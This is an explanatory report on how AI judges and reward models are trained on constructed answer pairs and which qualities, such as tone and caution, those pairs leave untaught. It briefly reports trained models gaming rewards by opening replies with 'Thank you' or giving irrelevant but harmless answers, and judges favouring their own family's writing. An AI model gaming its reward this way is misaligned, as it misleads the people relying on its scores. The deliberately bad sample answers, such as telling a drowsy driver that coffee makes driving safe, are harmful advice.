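# What AI judges trained on constructed response pairs do not learn to assess

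## How a judge can be trained without human labels

A large language model can write many different answers to one request, and developers need a way to tell which are better. A program can often check a sum or a piece of code. A summary, a letter or a piece of advice has no answer key, so developers ask people which of two answers they prefer, or they use another language model, called a *judge*, to choose. The judge receives a request and two answers, usually writes out some reasoning, and ends with a verdict on which answer is better. A *reward model* scores one answer to a request without writing out reasoning, and better answers should get higher scores.

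*J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a Meta study of AI judges, points out that judging is used at every stage of a model's development. Many public leaderboards rank chatbots by having one fixed judge compare their answers. A system can also draft several answers to a user's question and return only the one with the highest score. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) lists this use alongside filtering training data. The heaviest use is in training itself. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook, describes the classic procedure. Developers first teach a model to follow requests, then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, and finally adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher scores. That last step does not reward qualities that the reward model fails to detect.

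### From comparisons to scores

People who supply preferences usually see two answers and pick one. The answer they pick is the *chosen* answer and the other is the *rejected* answer. To get from such choices to scores, most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. It assumes that every answer has a hidden strength and that people's choices reflect those strengths with some noise. If answer A has the score a and answer B the score b, then

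P(A beats B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. Then e^2 is about 7.39 and e^1 is about 2.72, so A wins with probability 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 73 per cent. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same result, because the probability depends only on the difference between the scores. Training raises the probability of the choices people made. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the response people chose. In this example, the penalty is 0.31 if they chose A and 1.31 if they chose B.

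This calculation includes only which response the person chose, not why they preferred it or by how much. According to Lambert, Meta's developers added a term for the size of the preference when they trained Llama 2, but removed it for Llama 3 because it no longer helped much.

### Why developers look for a substitute

Those single bits are expensive. Lambert puts one human comparison at about a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, and one comparison by a leading AI model at less than a cent. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) find a similar gap. They estimate $1.30 per human comparison, by dividing an earlier project's crowdworker bill by the number of examples it produced, and about one cent for a pair of answers that models both wrote and labelled. Those labels came from a judge's votes, whereas constructed pairs are labelled by how they were made, but the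 order of magnitude should carry over. At equal spending, models trained on the cheap pairs did at least as well as models trained on human comparisons, though a language model judged the results.

Paying for human labels also doesn't guarantee that they are reliable. Two of the study's authors labelled the same 50 comparisons for each of two tasks, and they agreed on 80 per cent for general helpfulness and 60 per cent for summaries. These figures are rough because the samples are small, but 60 per cent is not far above the 50 per cent expected if both had chosen at random.

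Human comparisons also go out of date. Annotators rank answers written by current models, and as models improve, some of the faults in those answers disappear and new ones appear. The old comparisons are little help in judging the new faults. Lambert therefore advises developers to collect preferences on answers from the model family they are currently training, which means paying again as the models change. By his account, a small contract runs for six weeks and costs about $500,000, and the buyer should expect to throw away a good part of the early batches. Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Taught Evaluators*, give both cost and staleness as reasons for doing without human labels altogether.

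One substitute for human labels is AI feedback, in which an existing model chooses the better of two answers. When both answers come from the same model and the same prompt, they are often about equally good, so the choice between them means little. *RLCD* (Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a user wants to make a damaging claim about somebody. Both of the model's replies went along with the plan, yet the scoring model preferred one with a probability of 0.58. A reward model trained on many such choices learns largely from noise.

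Developers can instead decide which of two answers will be labeled better before either exists. They can make one answer worse on purpose or take it from a source they know to be weaker. The result is a *constructed pair*. Its label is a *label by construction*, which comes from how the pair was made rather than from anyone's comparison of the finished answers.

### The Self-Taught Evaluator

The current form of this approach to training judges dates to August 2024, when Wang and colleagues at Meta published their method. It requires a pool of requests and a *seed model*, the language model from which the judge's training starts. They used Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta.

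The requests came from WildChat, a collection of about a million logged conversations between people and ChatGPT. Mixtral, another open model, sorted them into categories, and the team kept 20,582 from the "reasoning" category because it expected these to be challenging. No pairs came from requests in the other categories, which included creative writing, advice and playing a character. Compared with WildChat as a whole, the selected requests were more often about logic and science and less often about relationships and entertainment.

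For each request, Mixtral first wrote a normal answer. It was then instructed to alter the request into one "highly relevant but not semantically identical" to the original, and to write a good answer to the altered version. If a user asks how to get red wine out of a wool carpet, for example, the altered request might ask about a cotton tablecloth. A good answer to that might recommend boiling water, which could ruin the wool. The second answer is fluent and would help someone with a stained tablecloth, but not this user. The recipe labels it the worse answer without anyone having to read it.

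The next step generates written reasoning for training, because a label alone does not teach a model to reason its way to a verdict. The current model received the request, the two answers in random order, and a standard prompt to act as an impartial judge and consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. For each pair, the team sampled up to 15 judgments, each containing reasoning and a verdict. They discarded the judgments that disagreed with the label and kept one of the rest at random. If no judgment agreed, they dropped the pair, which excluded pairs that the current model could not yet judge as intended.

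The team then fine-tuned the seed model, training it further on a small, specialised set of examples: the text of the kept judgments. This taught it to produce the reasoning along with the verdict. Mixtral supplied the judgments for the first round, and the judge trained in the previous round supplied them for each later one. Each round started from the original seed model, not from the latest judge. After five rounds, the score on RewardBench, a widely used test of judges and reward models, had risen from 75.4 to 88.3 per cent.

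This loop used no human preferences, but the seed model had already gone through ordinary training to suit them. Wang and colleagues name that earlier training as a condition of the method, because the starting model must be able to give reasonable verdicts. "Without human labels" therefore describes only the judge's own training.

Labelling by construction makes one answer in each pair the winner, even though the two can show little visible difference in quality, as one of their published training examples shows. The user asks for the difference in percentage between 16,200 and 12,000. Both answers calculate 35 per cent with the same steps and nearly the same wording, but the first calls it a "percentage difference" and the second a "percentage increase". The kept judgment gives both answers full marks for accuracy, relevance, clarity and use of the formula, then picks the first because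 its term is more specific. A reader could defend the opposite verdict just as well, since 35 per cent is the increase from 12,000 to 16,200.

### Other constructions

Altering the request is one of several ways to determine in advance which response in a pair will be worse. The most direct is to tell a model to write a bad answer to the original request. Wang and colleagues also tried this, and it produced a somewhat weaker judge (80.7 on RewardBench, against 83.8 for altered requests under the same conditions). Another way is to insert errors into a good answer. Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025) did this with image descriptions in *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations*. In their example, a "bustling downtown area" with towers of 40 to 50 storeys becomes a quiet suburb with buildings of 10 to 15.

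Developers can also take the rejected answer from a weaker model, as *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) proposes for training models that answer requests. Finally, they can give one model two opposed prompts. Yang and colleagues did this to train a reward model a year before the Self-Taught Evaluator. One prompt asked for a harmless reply and the other for a harmful one, and they kept the wording otherwise as similar as they could. They acknowledged that this method makes the labels more often right but produces pairs that lie further from the boundary between good and bad than ordinary pairs do.

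Labels assigned without human judgement can be wrong. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) checked labels that always marked the larger model's answer as the chosen one. Only 17.6 to 23.6 per cent of the pairs had one correct and one wrong answer, mostly because both answers in the other pairs were wrong. Among the pairs with one correct answer, the label was right in 84.5 to 89.1 per cent of cases on search tasks but in only 66.3 to 66.8 per cent on reasoning tasks. Training can still work when many labels are wrong. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* proves, for a simplified mathematical setting, that a model still improves when trained on partly wrong labels, as long as the chosen answers are more correct on average.

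Such random mistakes tend to cancel out over many pairs, but a systematic gap does not. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data have high noise and low bias, while synthetic data have the reverse.

The altered-request method has stayed in use for a long time by this field's standards. Whitehouse and colleagues trained their judges on 17,000 WildChat pairs made this way, plus 5,000 mathematics pairs in which the rejected answer does not match the known solution. They replaced fine-tuning on kept judgments with reinforcement learning, which rewards the judge when its verdict matches the label. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues, 2026) uses a narrower method derived from the altered request. It changes an answer to reverse how it rates on one stated criterion, such as whether it contains made-up facts,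 and a separate model then audits the label.

It is less clear how much of this reaches the products people use. Lambert finds that purpose-trained judges are not widely used in documented training recipes, since the leading general models already judge well enough for most needs. Constructed pairs are more widely used. The training data for *Olmo 3* (2025), an openly released language model, combined pairs from a stronger and a weaker model with pairs labelled by a judge, and its developers report that the two kinds brought different gains.

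### What a pair can vary

Two answers to the same request rarely differ in only one respect. Suppose a user writes, "My neighbour's dog barks every night. Write a note I can put through the door." One answer is a friendly four-line note that suggests a chat, written as if the neighbour has not noticed the barking. The other fills a page, proposes several remedies, threatens a formal complaint, and cites a council noise rule that does not exist. The second note is more thorough but less accurate. The first is warmer, but perhaps too soft for someone who has already complained twice. Accuracy, thoroughness, warmth and firmness are *quality dimensions*, meaning respects in which answers can be better or worse.

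A person who compares the two notes weighs all of this at once. Each choice is a single bit, but over thousands of comparisons the labels come to reflect a general dislike of threats, even if nobody wrote it down as a rule. Nobody does this weighing for a constructed pair. Under the altered-request recipe, the rejected answer might be a note about the neighbour's parking, as warm and as long as the chosen one but about the wrong problem. Its label would be correct, but it would not depend on warmth.

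Lambert describes preference tuning, the stage of training where reward models and many judges are used, as largely about style and subtle human preferences that are hard to quantify. People can express such preferences by comparing responses, without having to name them. When the label instead comes from how a pair was constructed, it can reflect only the differences that the pair's maker, or the weaker model, put into the responses.

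## Which differences each way of building pairs can produce

A constructed pair can teach a judge about a quality dimension only if three conditions hold. The generator (the model that writes the answers) must be able to change that dimension. The developer must know which direction is worse without asking anyone. The rest of the answer must stay roughly the same, or the judge may instead learn a *confounder*, an unwanted difference that correlates with the label.

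Yang and colleagues set out two similar rules for RLCD, their method of opposed prompts. The positive prompt should be more likely than the negative one to produce the wanted quality, and the two should otherwise be worded alike. Because their models responded to very small hints, they advise developers to focus more on keeping the prompts alike than on making the contrast strong. Neither rule addresses whether more of the quality is better. They assumed it was for harmlessness, helpfulness and good story outlines, which they were training for.

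### One question and five rejected answers

Suppose a user writes, "I take a prescribed tablet every morning and it makes me a bit drowsy. I've got a six-hour drive tomorrow. Should I skip it?" A decent answer might be: "Don't skip it before you've checked. Ring your pharmacist today, because some medicines are risky to miss and others can wait until you arrive. If you feel drowsy tomorrow, don't drive."

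The table gives a made-up example of the rejected answer that each method might produce.

| Method | Rejected answer | What moved |
|---|---|---|
| Altered request (now about a long flight) | "Take it at your usual time and keep the packet in your hand luggage." | Relevance, and safety by accident |
| Inserted error | The same answer, but ending "If you feel drowsy tomorrow, a strong coffee will clear it before you drive." | Accuracy, and caution with it |
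| "Write a bad answer" | "Skip it, don't skip it, who cares. You'll be fine." | Accuracy, caution, tone and detail |
| Weaker model | "It is important to take medication as prescribed. Long drives can be tiring, so take regular breaks." | Completeness and directness |
| Opposed prompts ("careful" against "careless") | "Yes, skip it. One day off won't hurt and you'll be wide awake." | Caution, and accuracy with it |

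Every row changes more than one dimension. Even the single sentence about coffee makes the answer less cautious as well as less accurate. With opposed prompts, the model also writes a new chosen answer. Under the "careful" prompt it might reply, "Please don't drive tomorrow, and see your doctor before you change anything." Many people would find that less useful than the decent answer above, but this method labels it the better of its pair.

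### What moves, and what moves with it

*PopAlign* (2024), a study of contrasting answers, sorts pair-building methods by whether the contrast comes from two prompts, two models, or two pipelines of which one is better. For quality dimensions, it matters more whether the developer chooses the flaw in advance. Developers do this when they insert an error, but if they sample a weaker model, they learn what is wrong with the answer only afterwards and may not find out at all.

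**Altered requests.** In the recipe from Wang and colleagues, one model answers both the original request and an altered version of it as well as it can, so on average the two answers should be about equally fluent, polite and careful. The second answer is less relevant to the original request and usually less correct for this particular user, to a degree that depends on how much the request changed. If it changed very little, the second answer may still be good, as in the pair that put the same 35 per cent under two names.

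Tone can enter such a pair only when the user asks for a particular tone. If the user asks for a friendly note and the altered request is for a stern one, the rejected note has the wrong tone because it isn't what the user asked for. The judge then sees an example of a response that ignores an instruction about tone. The driver with the tablet gave no such instruction, so altering the request teaches the judge nothing about how warm the reply should be.

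**Inserted errors.** Making an answer worse on purpose is called *corruption*, and inserting an error is its most controlled form. Lin and colleagues told their model to change details such as numbers or the attributes of objects while preserving style, structure and length. In the published example, the model not only made the towers shorter but also changed glass façades to brick and afternoon sunlight to "evening moonlight", so a judge could reject the description without checking the towers' height.

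They built pairs differently for questions with short answers, because changing "A" to "D" would often produce an obviously wrong answer and teach the judge little. They sampled 16 answers to each question, took the most common one as chosen, and picked a different one at random as rejected. They kept a question only if at least five of the answers agreed. These pairs are meant to differ in correctness, although the most common answer can be wrong.

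Editing also introduces unintended differences. *RATE* (2024), a method for measuring what reward models respond to, uses a language model to rewrite texts so that one attribute changes, for example turning a negative film review into a positive one. Rewriters also change other attributes, and this affects the rewards, so a second rewrite back to the original sentiment may not restore the original reward. The method therefore compares a text rewritten once with a text rewritten twice, so that both contain the rewriter's unintended changes. A pair with an inserted error usually lacks this protection, because only the rejected answer has been edited.

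The same technique can target any attribute that a developer can name. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) includes a prompt for improving an answer in one attribute while "strictly preserving" all others. In the prompt's last check, the model must confirm that the chosen attribute improved, but it is never told to confirm that the others stayed the same. *Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis* (2026) adds a separate test of whether a stated criterion explains why one answer in a pair ranks above the other.

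The instruction "Write a bad answer" doesn't specify which faults the model should introduce. The result may be rude, short and wrong all at once, and a judge can then reject it for any one of those faults. This method produced the weaker judge in Wang and colleagues' comparison. They don't explain why, but a plausible reason is that the faults are obvious and occur together. The method can change tone by making the answer insulting. A judge can learn from this that insults are bad, but not how warm a reply to an anxious driver should be.

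**Weaker models.** *Weak-model sampling* takes the rejected answer from a less capable model. Kim, Bae and colleagues used it in *Aligning Large Language Models through Synthetic Feedback* (2023) with Meta's LLaMA models of 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters. They assumed that a larger model, more example conversations in the prompt and better examples would each improve the answer. They ranked five set-ups on that basis and used the ranking to build pairs of answers.

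Kim and colleagues acknowledge that these assumptions "are often wrong", and prompts could matter more than size. GPT-4 compared each set-up with Alpaca-7B, another open model, in 160 judgments. The 7-billion-parameter model with carefully written examples won 52 of them and the 30-billion-parameter model with standard examples won 39, so ranking by size alone would have put these two in the wrong order. The careful examples also contained longer answers with more attention to format. Kim and colleagues used them for the top-ranked set-up, so length and layout accompanied the label by design.

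Kim and colleagues filtered the pairs by discarding answers with phrases such as "I don't know" and applying a rule about length. They also kept only the pairs on which a second reward model, trained on data from a community question-and-answer site, agreed. The gap between models was evidently not enough by itself, because without the phrase and length filter, the final reward model's agreement with human choices about helpfulness fell from 65.2 to 55.5 per cent. Always picking the longer answer would have scored 59.4 per cent.

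Sometimes "I don't know" is the right answer, but a reward model can't learn when to prefer it if the phrase filter removes such answers from its pairs. The language model that Kim and colleagues trained against their reward model fell from 65.6 to 62.3 on honesty, which they link to expressing uncertainty, while its helpfulness and harmlessness scores rose. This is weak evidence that the filter did harm, because the whole test has only 221 items and the reward model itself scored 78.7 on honesty.

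Model size can still be an adequate label for which response is better when the set-ups are otherwise alike. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* compared size-based labels with GPT-4o's labels on the same pairs of responses, which came from models with 3 and 1.5 billion parameters. Models trained on either set of labels performed about equally well, except on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares answers to open-ended requests. That exception deserves some weight because AlpacaEval 2 is closer than most tests to the subject of this report.

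**Opposed prompts.** Yang and colleagues put a short description in brackets just before the model's reply. They wrote one pair of descriptions for helpfulness and 16 for harmlessness, including "thoughtful response" against "thoughtless response" and a "very kind person" against a "really evil person". In one pair for story outlines, the positive prompt described an outline with "interesting twists and turns" and the negative prompt described a very generic one. Another negative prompt described an outline on a slightly different topic, which is close to an altered request.

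With this method, the developer can name almost any quality, but the pairs still differ in other ways too. In early trials, prompts that mentioned politeness led the system to open most replies with "Thank you" or "Sorry" as an easy way to raise the reward, so Yang and colleagues removed many of those mentions. In another version, they used prompts about harmlessness alone. The model trained on the resulting rewards often gave replies unrelated to the conversation, since such replies are rarely harmful.

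They also compared labels based on the prompts with labels chosen by the model that had written the answers, using the same pairs for both. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the prompt-based labels worked much better, and GPT-4 preferred the resulting outputs in 76 to 89 per cent of comparisons, depending on the task. With a 30-billion-parameter model, the advantage nearly vanished for harmlessness and reversed slightly for helpfulness. For story outlines, the most literary of the three tasks, GPT-4 preferred the outputs from prompt-based labels in only 36 per cent of comparisons, so by its judgement the larger model's choices were a better guide than the prompts.

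### Dimensions against methods

In the next table, "aimed" means a developer can change the dimension on purpose and knows which side is worse. "Side effect" means the dimension may change without anyone controlling how. "Unclear" means the method can change the dimension, but which side is worse depends on the case or the person.

| Dimension | Altered request | Inserted error | "Write a bad answer" | Weaker model | Opposed prompts |
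|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Aimed | Rarely changes | Side effect | Side effect | Aimed |
| Accuracy | Side effect | Aimed | Side effect | Side effect | Aimed |
| Completeness | Side effect | Rarely changes | Side effect | Side effect | Aimed |
| Length and layout | Rarely changes | Rarely changes | Side effect | Side effect | Side effect |
| Warmth of tone | Only if the user asked for a tone | Rarely changes | Side effect | Side effect | Unclear |
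| Caution | Rarely changes | Side effect | Side effect | Side effect | Unclear |
| Literary quality | Rarely changes | Rarely changes | Side effect | Side effect | Aimed for crude contrasts, otherwise unclear |
| Fit to one person's taste | Rarely changes | Rarely changes | Side effect | Side effect | Unclear |

These entries follow from how the methods work, and measurements exist for only a few of them. The two columns of side effects cover every dimension, but when tone, length and accuracy fall together, a judge trained on those pairs cannot learn which of them determined the label.

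### What the measurements show

*FinRegQA-EU* (Rakhmasari, Yu and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,134 questions about financial regulation that banks and other firms had put to two EU regulators, along with the official answers. Two 70-billion-parameter models, Llama 3.3 and Apertus, answered each question. Three judge models from other families then scored every answer from 1 to 5 on four criteria. The project kept a pair only if all three judges preferred the same answer and at least one put the gap at 1.5 points or more. That left 359 pairs, about one for every six questions.

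The average gap between chosen and rejected answers was 1.998 points for accuracy, 1.461 for completeness, 1.218 for citation quality and 0.928 for topic coherence (whether the answer stays on the subject). After filtering, the team corrupted the rejected answers by swapping one law or article for another, or by adding invented citations and claims.

The figures can't show that corruption mostly affects facts, although the gaps fall in the order one would expect if it did. Rakhmasari and colleagues attribute the wide separation to the judges' filter, which was applied before any corruption. They say corruption widened it further, but they give no scores for the corrupted answers. They also didn't train a model on the filtered pairs alone, which would have isolated what corruption added. The four numbers therefore describe how two models' answers differ when judges agree strongly about them.

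The gaps are also absolute, so they ignore direction. If the rejected answer stayed on topic better than the chosen one, the difference still counted towards the average. Topic coherence also had less room to vary than accuracy, because both models averaged above 4 on coherence and only about 2 on accuracy.

The figure for citation quality is the least reliable. Two of the three judges agreed on it barely more than chance would predict, scoring 0.014 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Later in the project, a model fine-tuned on the chosen answers cited about five sources per answer and earned the highest overall judge score. But when the team used a rule-based check to compare its citations with the official answers, it scored 0.181 on a scale from 0 to 1, below the untrained model's 0.245. The judges had apparently treated a large number of citations as a sign of good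 citations.

These pairs also contain confounders. Llama wrote the chosen answer in 286 of the 359 pairs, or 80 per cent, so its general style correlates with the "chosen" label. In the published example of an invented citation, the rejected answer also contains the phrase "no specific provision identified", which the team had told its models to write when they could not find a source. A model trained on many such pairs could learn to avoid admitting that it found no source, as well as to avoid inventing one.

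Lin and colleagues offer indirect evidence by testing their image judge on separate dimensions before and after training. Its score for detecting hallucinations, which are details that are not in the picture, rose from 0.304 to 0.514, while its score for safety barely moved, from 0.317 to 0.329. Guessing between two answers would give about 0.5, so the trained judge was still not good at either. They suggest that the safety score barely moved because they never asked for toxic or biased answers when building the pairs. The match between what the pairs contained and what improved is suggestive but imperfect. On one benchmark, the score for a general category that draws on people's real preferences rose from 0.297 to 0.503, while the score for the general category of another benchmark stayed at 0.59.

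### Easy to write, hard to label

When constructed pairs leave out tone or caution, the reason is usually that the people building them don't know which version is worse. Any current model can produce the difference in text, for example by rewriting the tablet answer as "Contact a pharmacist. Do not drive if drowsy", or by adding four disclaimers to it.

A generator's ability limits which differences it can produce. It can't write a chosen answer better than its own best, and subtle flaws seem harder to produce than plain ones. Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025), in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, had GPT-4-Turbo write questions and make small, targeted edits for two reading-comprehension tests. Researchers in the field often preferred its work to the human originals because it followed the guidelines more closely, but its tests were generally easier. On one of them,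 GPT-4-Turbo answered both a question and its edited version correctly 56 per cent of the time when a model had written them, and 28 per cent when people had. The study looked at tests for models, not training pairs for judges, but the same tendency would fill a training set with easily spotted differences.

Where the generator is able enough, what matters is whether "worse" has a fixed meaning, and there are four cases to separate.

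Some kinds of damage make a response worse for practically everyone, whatever their taste. Examples are citing a law that does not exist, getting a sum wrong, answering a different question from the one asked, and telling a drowsy driver that coffee will make it safe to drive. In these pairs, labelling the damaged response as worse is sound, provided that the damage really took place.

Caution is different because it is a *non-monotone quality*, meaning that both too little and too much of it make an answer worse. "You'll be fine" is too little caution for the driver, and a page of warnings ending in advice never to drive again is too much. A developer can safely label either extreme as worse than the decent answer. If both answers were moderate, the right label would depend on the medicine, the road and how drowsy the person gets.

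The wording of RLCD shows how easily an upper limit gets lost. Yang and colleagues based their 16 pairs of descriptions on 16 instructions that Anthropic had written for a model that compares answers. Three of those instructions warn against overdoing it, for instance against replies that are "too preachy, obnoxious, or overly-reactive", but none of the pairs has a counterpart to that warning. The descriptions in each pair are opposites, so they don't specify the intermediate degree that the instruction called for.

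Other choices trade one virtue against another. The driver could get a two-line reply that is quick to act on, or a longer one that explains which kinds of medicine are risky to miss. A model can write both, but to label either as worse, someone has to decide how much explanation to give up for brevity. Harmlessness and helpfulness conflict in the same way. When Yang and colleagues compared their 30-billion version with a rival trained on AI feedback, GPT-4 rated their model's replies more helpful in 57 per cent of cases and less harmless in 58 per cent. Knowing how the pairs were built could not settle which of the two models was better.

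Finally, drivers want different things from an answer. Some want a plain instruction, while others feel patronised if they aren't given the reasons. A joke about motorway coffee pleases some and seems flippant to others. Even a perfect account of the situation would therefore not give these pairs a single correct label. A developer who labels the joking version as worse has recorded a preference, but in the judge's training data that label has the same form as one based on the fact about drowsiness.

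## What a judge learns from a pair and what stays as it was

A response pair directly trains a scoring model only on the differences between the two responses. A few lines of algebra show this for a very simple reward model. Real judges are more complicated, but the simple case explains much of what happens to qualities that constructed pairs leave out.

### A score with two weights

Suppose a reward model gives each answer two marks, one for how well it answers the question and one for how well its tone fits the user. It multiplies each mark by a weight and adds the results:

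score = w₁ × (answers the question) + w₂ × (tone fit)

For a given pair, let d₁ and d₂ be the chosen answer's marks minus the rejected answer's marks. The chosen answer then leads by m = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the model expects the chosen answer to win with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

Training reduces the penalty, −log P, by moving each weight a small step in the direction that lowers it fastest. Differentiating the penalty gives the size of each move, where η is the step size:

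change in w₁ = η × (1 − P) × d₁

change in w₂ = η × (1 − P) × d₂

The factor 1 − P shrinks toward zero as the model assigns the label a higher probability. It is the same for both weights, so their changes differ only through d₁ and d₂. If both answers fit the user's tone equally well, d₂ is zero and w₂ does not change, however many such pairs the developer adds.

A model starts with a weight w₁ of 0.5 for answering the question and a weight w₂ of 0.2 for tone. It is trained on pairs in which the chosen answer scores one mark higher for answering the question and the same for tone. At first P is 0.62. With a step size of 1, the first pair raises w₁ to 0.88 and leaves w₂ at 0.2. The table gives the probability that the model prefers the first answer in three kinds of pair, before training and after w₁ has reached 4.

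| First answer compared with the second | Before, weights (0.5, 0.2) | After, weights (4, 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| One mark better at answering, same tone | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Equally good at answering, one mark better in tone | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 0.2 marks worse at answering, one mark better in tone | 0.525 | 0.354 |

In the second row, the model remains nearly indifferent to tone, as the algebra predicts. In the third, it used to lean towards the kinder answer and now leans against it, although its tone weight never changed. Before training, one mark of tone could make up for 0.4 marks of relevance, but now it can make up for only 0.05. A dimension that the pairs leave out therefore loses influence whenever it competes with one they include. A test that varied only tone would miss this loss.

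Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove a general version for linear scores. The error in the fitted weights shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of comparisons, but they measure error in each direction only to the extent that the pairs vary in it. If a feature never differs within a pair, its weight can be very wrong without adding to the measured error, and more pairs of the same kind do not correct it.

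They also construct cases in which a system that always picks the highest-scoring answer falls short of the best possible choice by a fixed amount, however much data it has. In their setting, a more cautious method that marks down answers unlike those in the data does approach the best choice.

### Where a neural network departs from the algebra

A language model has no separate weight for tone. Zhu and colleagues keep the features fixed and fit only the last layer, but they note that the features could also change in OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early model trained on human feedback. When the same parameters help compute both relevance and tone, an update from a pair about relevance can also shift how the model rates tone, for better or worse. The equations describe a reward model directly, but they apply only by analogy to a judge that writes out its reasoning, because fine-tuning teaches that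 judge to reproduce the text of judgments.

These side effects can be large. In one comparison, Wang and colleagues, who built the Self-Taught Evaluator, trained the same seed model on correct and incorrect solutions to school mathematics problems. Its safety score on RewardBench rose from 69.2 to 79.4. Read strictly, the algebra would predict no change. Perhaps the judge learned to compare answers more carefully, which helped it apply what the seed model had already learned about dangerous requests. Its score on the benchmark's harder chat questions barely changed, from 58.9 to 58.8.

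The claim must therefore be weaker for a neural network. Training on pairs whose two responses have the same tone can still change how a judge treats tone, but nothing in the labels makes that change an improvement.

A judge can also fail to learn a quality that does vary, because pairs it already confidently ranks correctly change its weights very little. In the worked example, 1 − P falls from 0.38 at the start to 0.018 when w₁ reaches 4. If the chosen answers had also been slightly better in tone, each pair would by then move the tone weight only about a twentieth as far as at the start.

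*Gradient Starvation* (2020) studies this effect in neural networks. In its simplest experiment, a small network learned to separate two groups of points on a plane. When a slight shift in the points allowed a straight line to separate the groups, the network relied almost entirely on horizontal position and ignored vertical position. Longer training and the usual remedies for overfitting did not change this. The paper also proves that, in a simplified network with two linked features, strengthening the stronger feature weakens the network's final response to the other.

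The rejected answer in a constructed pair often has one obvious fault and several subtle ones. If it is off topic and also a little cold, the judge may learn a lot about staying on topic but very little about coldness.

### The seed model's taste

The judge has to give a verdict on tone even when the pairs don't determine one. Much of that verdict comes from the preferences of the seed model, which date back to its original training on large amounts of text.

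Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. They had ten leading reward models score every entry in their vocabularies as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Meta's Llama tended to favour words about individual achievement and freedom, while those built on Google's Gemma tended to favour words about love and relationships. The same split appeared in the underlying language models before any preference training.

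The ten models had been trained differently, so the team also trained its own from small Llama and Gemma models, using the same pairs and settings for both. On a set of about 77,000 pairs, the gap between the Llama and Gemma versions narrowed during the first third of training, but a gap remained. With a second data set, the two versions came close to each other after roughly 100,000 pairs. A version built on Qwen, Alibaba's model family, still differed from both after that many.

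These were ordinary preference pairs, in which such values had some chance to vary. The Self-Taught Evaluator was trained on at most about 20,000 pairs, all from requests that called for reasoning, so it probably kept more of its seed model's taste. However, one-word answers to grand questions are a narrow test of taste, and Christian and colleagues studied reward models that don't write out reasoning.

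A judge's taste also affects whose writing it prefers. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained a separate copy of a smaller "student" model on each set of answers, then used the three large models to judge the students against one another. Their score compares two judges at a time. It measures how far a judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of both judges' win rates for that student, as a percentage of that average. If each judge gives its own student a 60 per cent win rate and the other judge gives that student 40 per cent, the average is 50 per cent and the score is 20 per cent.

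For GPT-4o and Gemini, the score was 23.6 per cent with one student model and 27.9 per cent with another. For GPT-4o and Llama it was close to zero with both, so the effect is common but not universal. It also weakened as the link between judge and generator became more distant:

| Relation between the judge and the model that wrote the student's training data | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
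| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had itself learned from the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Different models from the same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The judges did no better than chance at recognising their own students' answers. But a small text classifier identified which of the three students had written an answer 82.4 per cent of the time, so the answers differed detectably by student. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers to remove stylistic differences, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5 to 9.0 per cent. The effect was smallest on mathematics and larger on tasks with many acceptable answers, such as writing.

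When two judges differ, human labels help show which one is wrong. On pairs that people had already judged, GPT-4 made more mistakes in favour of models trained on its own output than against them, a difference of 17.8 percentage points in error rate.

Later work controls more carefully for quality, because a judge may favour its own family when that family writes better answers. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) took one family's answers at a time and compared how much support they received from different judges. Across four families of open models, judges gave their own family between 3.4 and 8.4 percentage points more support than the other judges did. Adding human verdicts as a control did not shrink the effect.

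Much of the statistical effect of belonging to the same family was associated with familiarity. Each judge assigned about twice as much probability per token to text from its own family as to text from the others. When Awuni and colleagues accounted for this difference, the effect fell by 61 per cent.

More capable models still favour their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answer 620 questions from practising doctors, then rank all eight answers with authorship hidden. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did. All eight models showed this bias, including some whose answers ranked among the weakest, and it remained with or without written criteria.

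None of these experiments trained a judge on constructed pairs, but the algebra suggests how such pairs would affect this bias. In the altered-request recipe, one model writes both answers, so training does nothing to correct a preference for familiar writing. If the chosen answer comes from a model related to the seed model and the rejected answer from an unrelated one, training rewards the preference. The Self-Taught Evaluator may have acquired preferences from two models, since it started as a Llama model and its first round of training used judgments written by Mixtral.

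### When the wrong difference predicts the label

The equations apply in the same way to every difference in a pair, whether or not the developer intended it. Suppose each chosen answer scores one mark higher for answering the question and is also one unit longer, and that the starting weights are 0.5 for answering and zero for length. Both weights receive the same updates. By the time the model assigns the labels a probability of 0.98, the weight for answering is 2.25 and the weight for length is 1.75. Given a relevant answer and an irrelevant one that is 1.5 units longer, the model now prefers the irrelevant one with a probability of 0.59.

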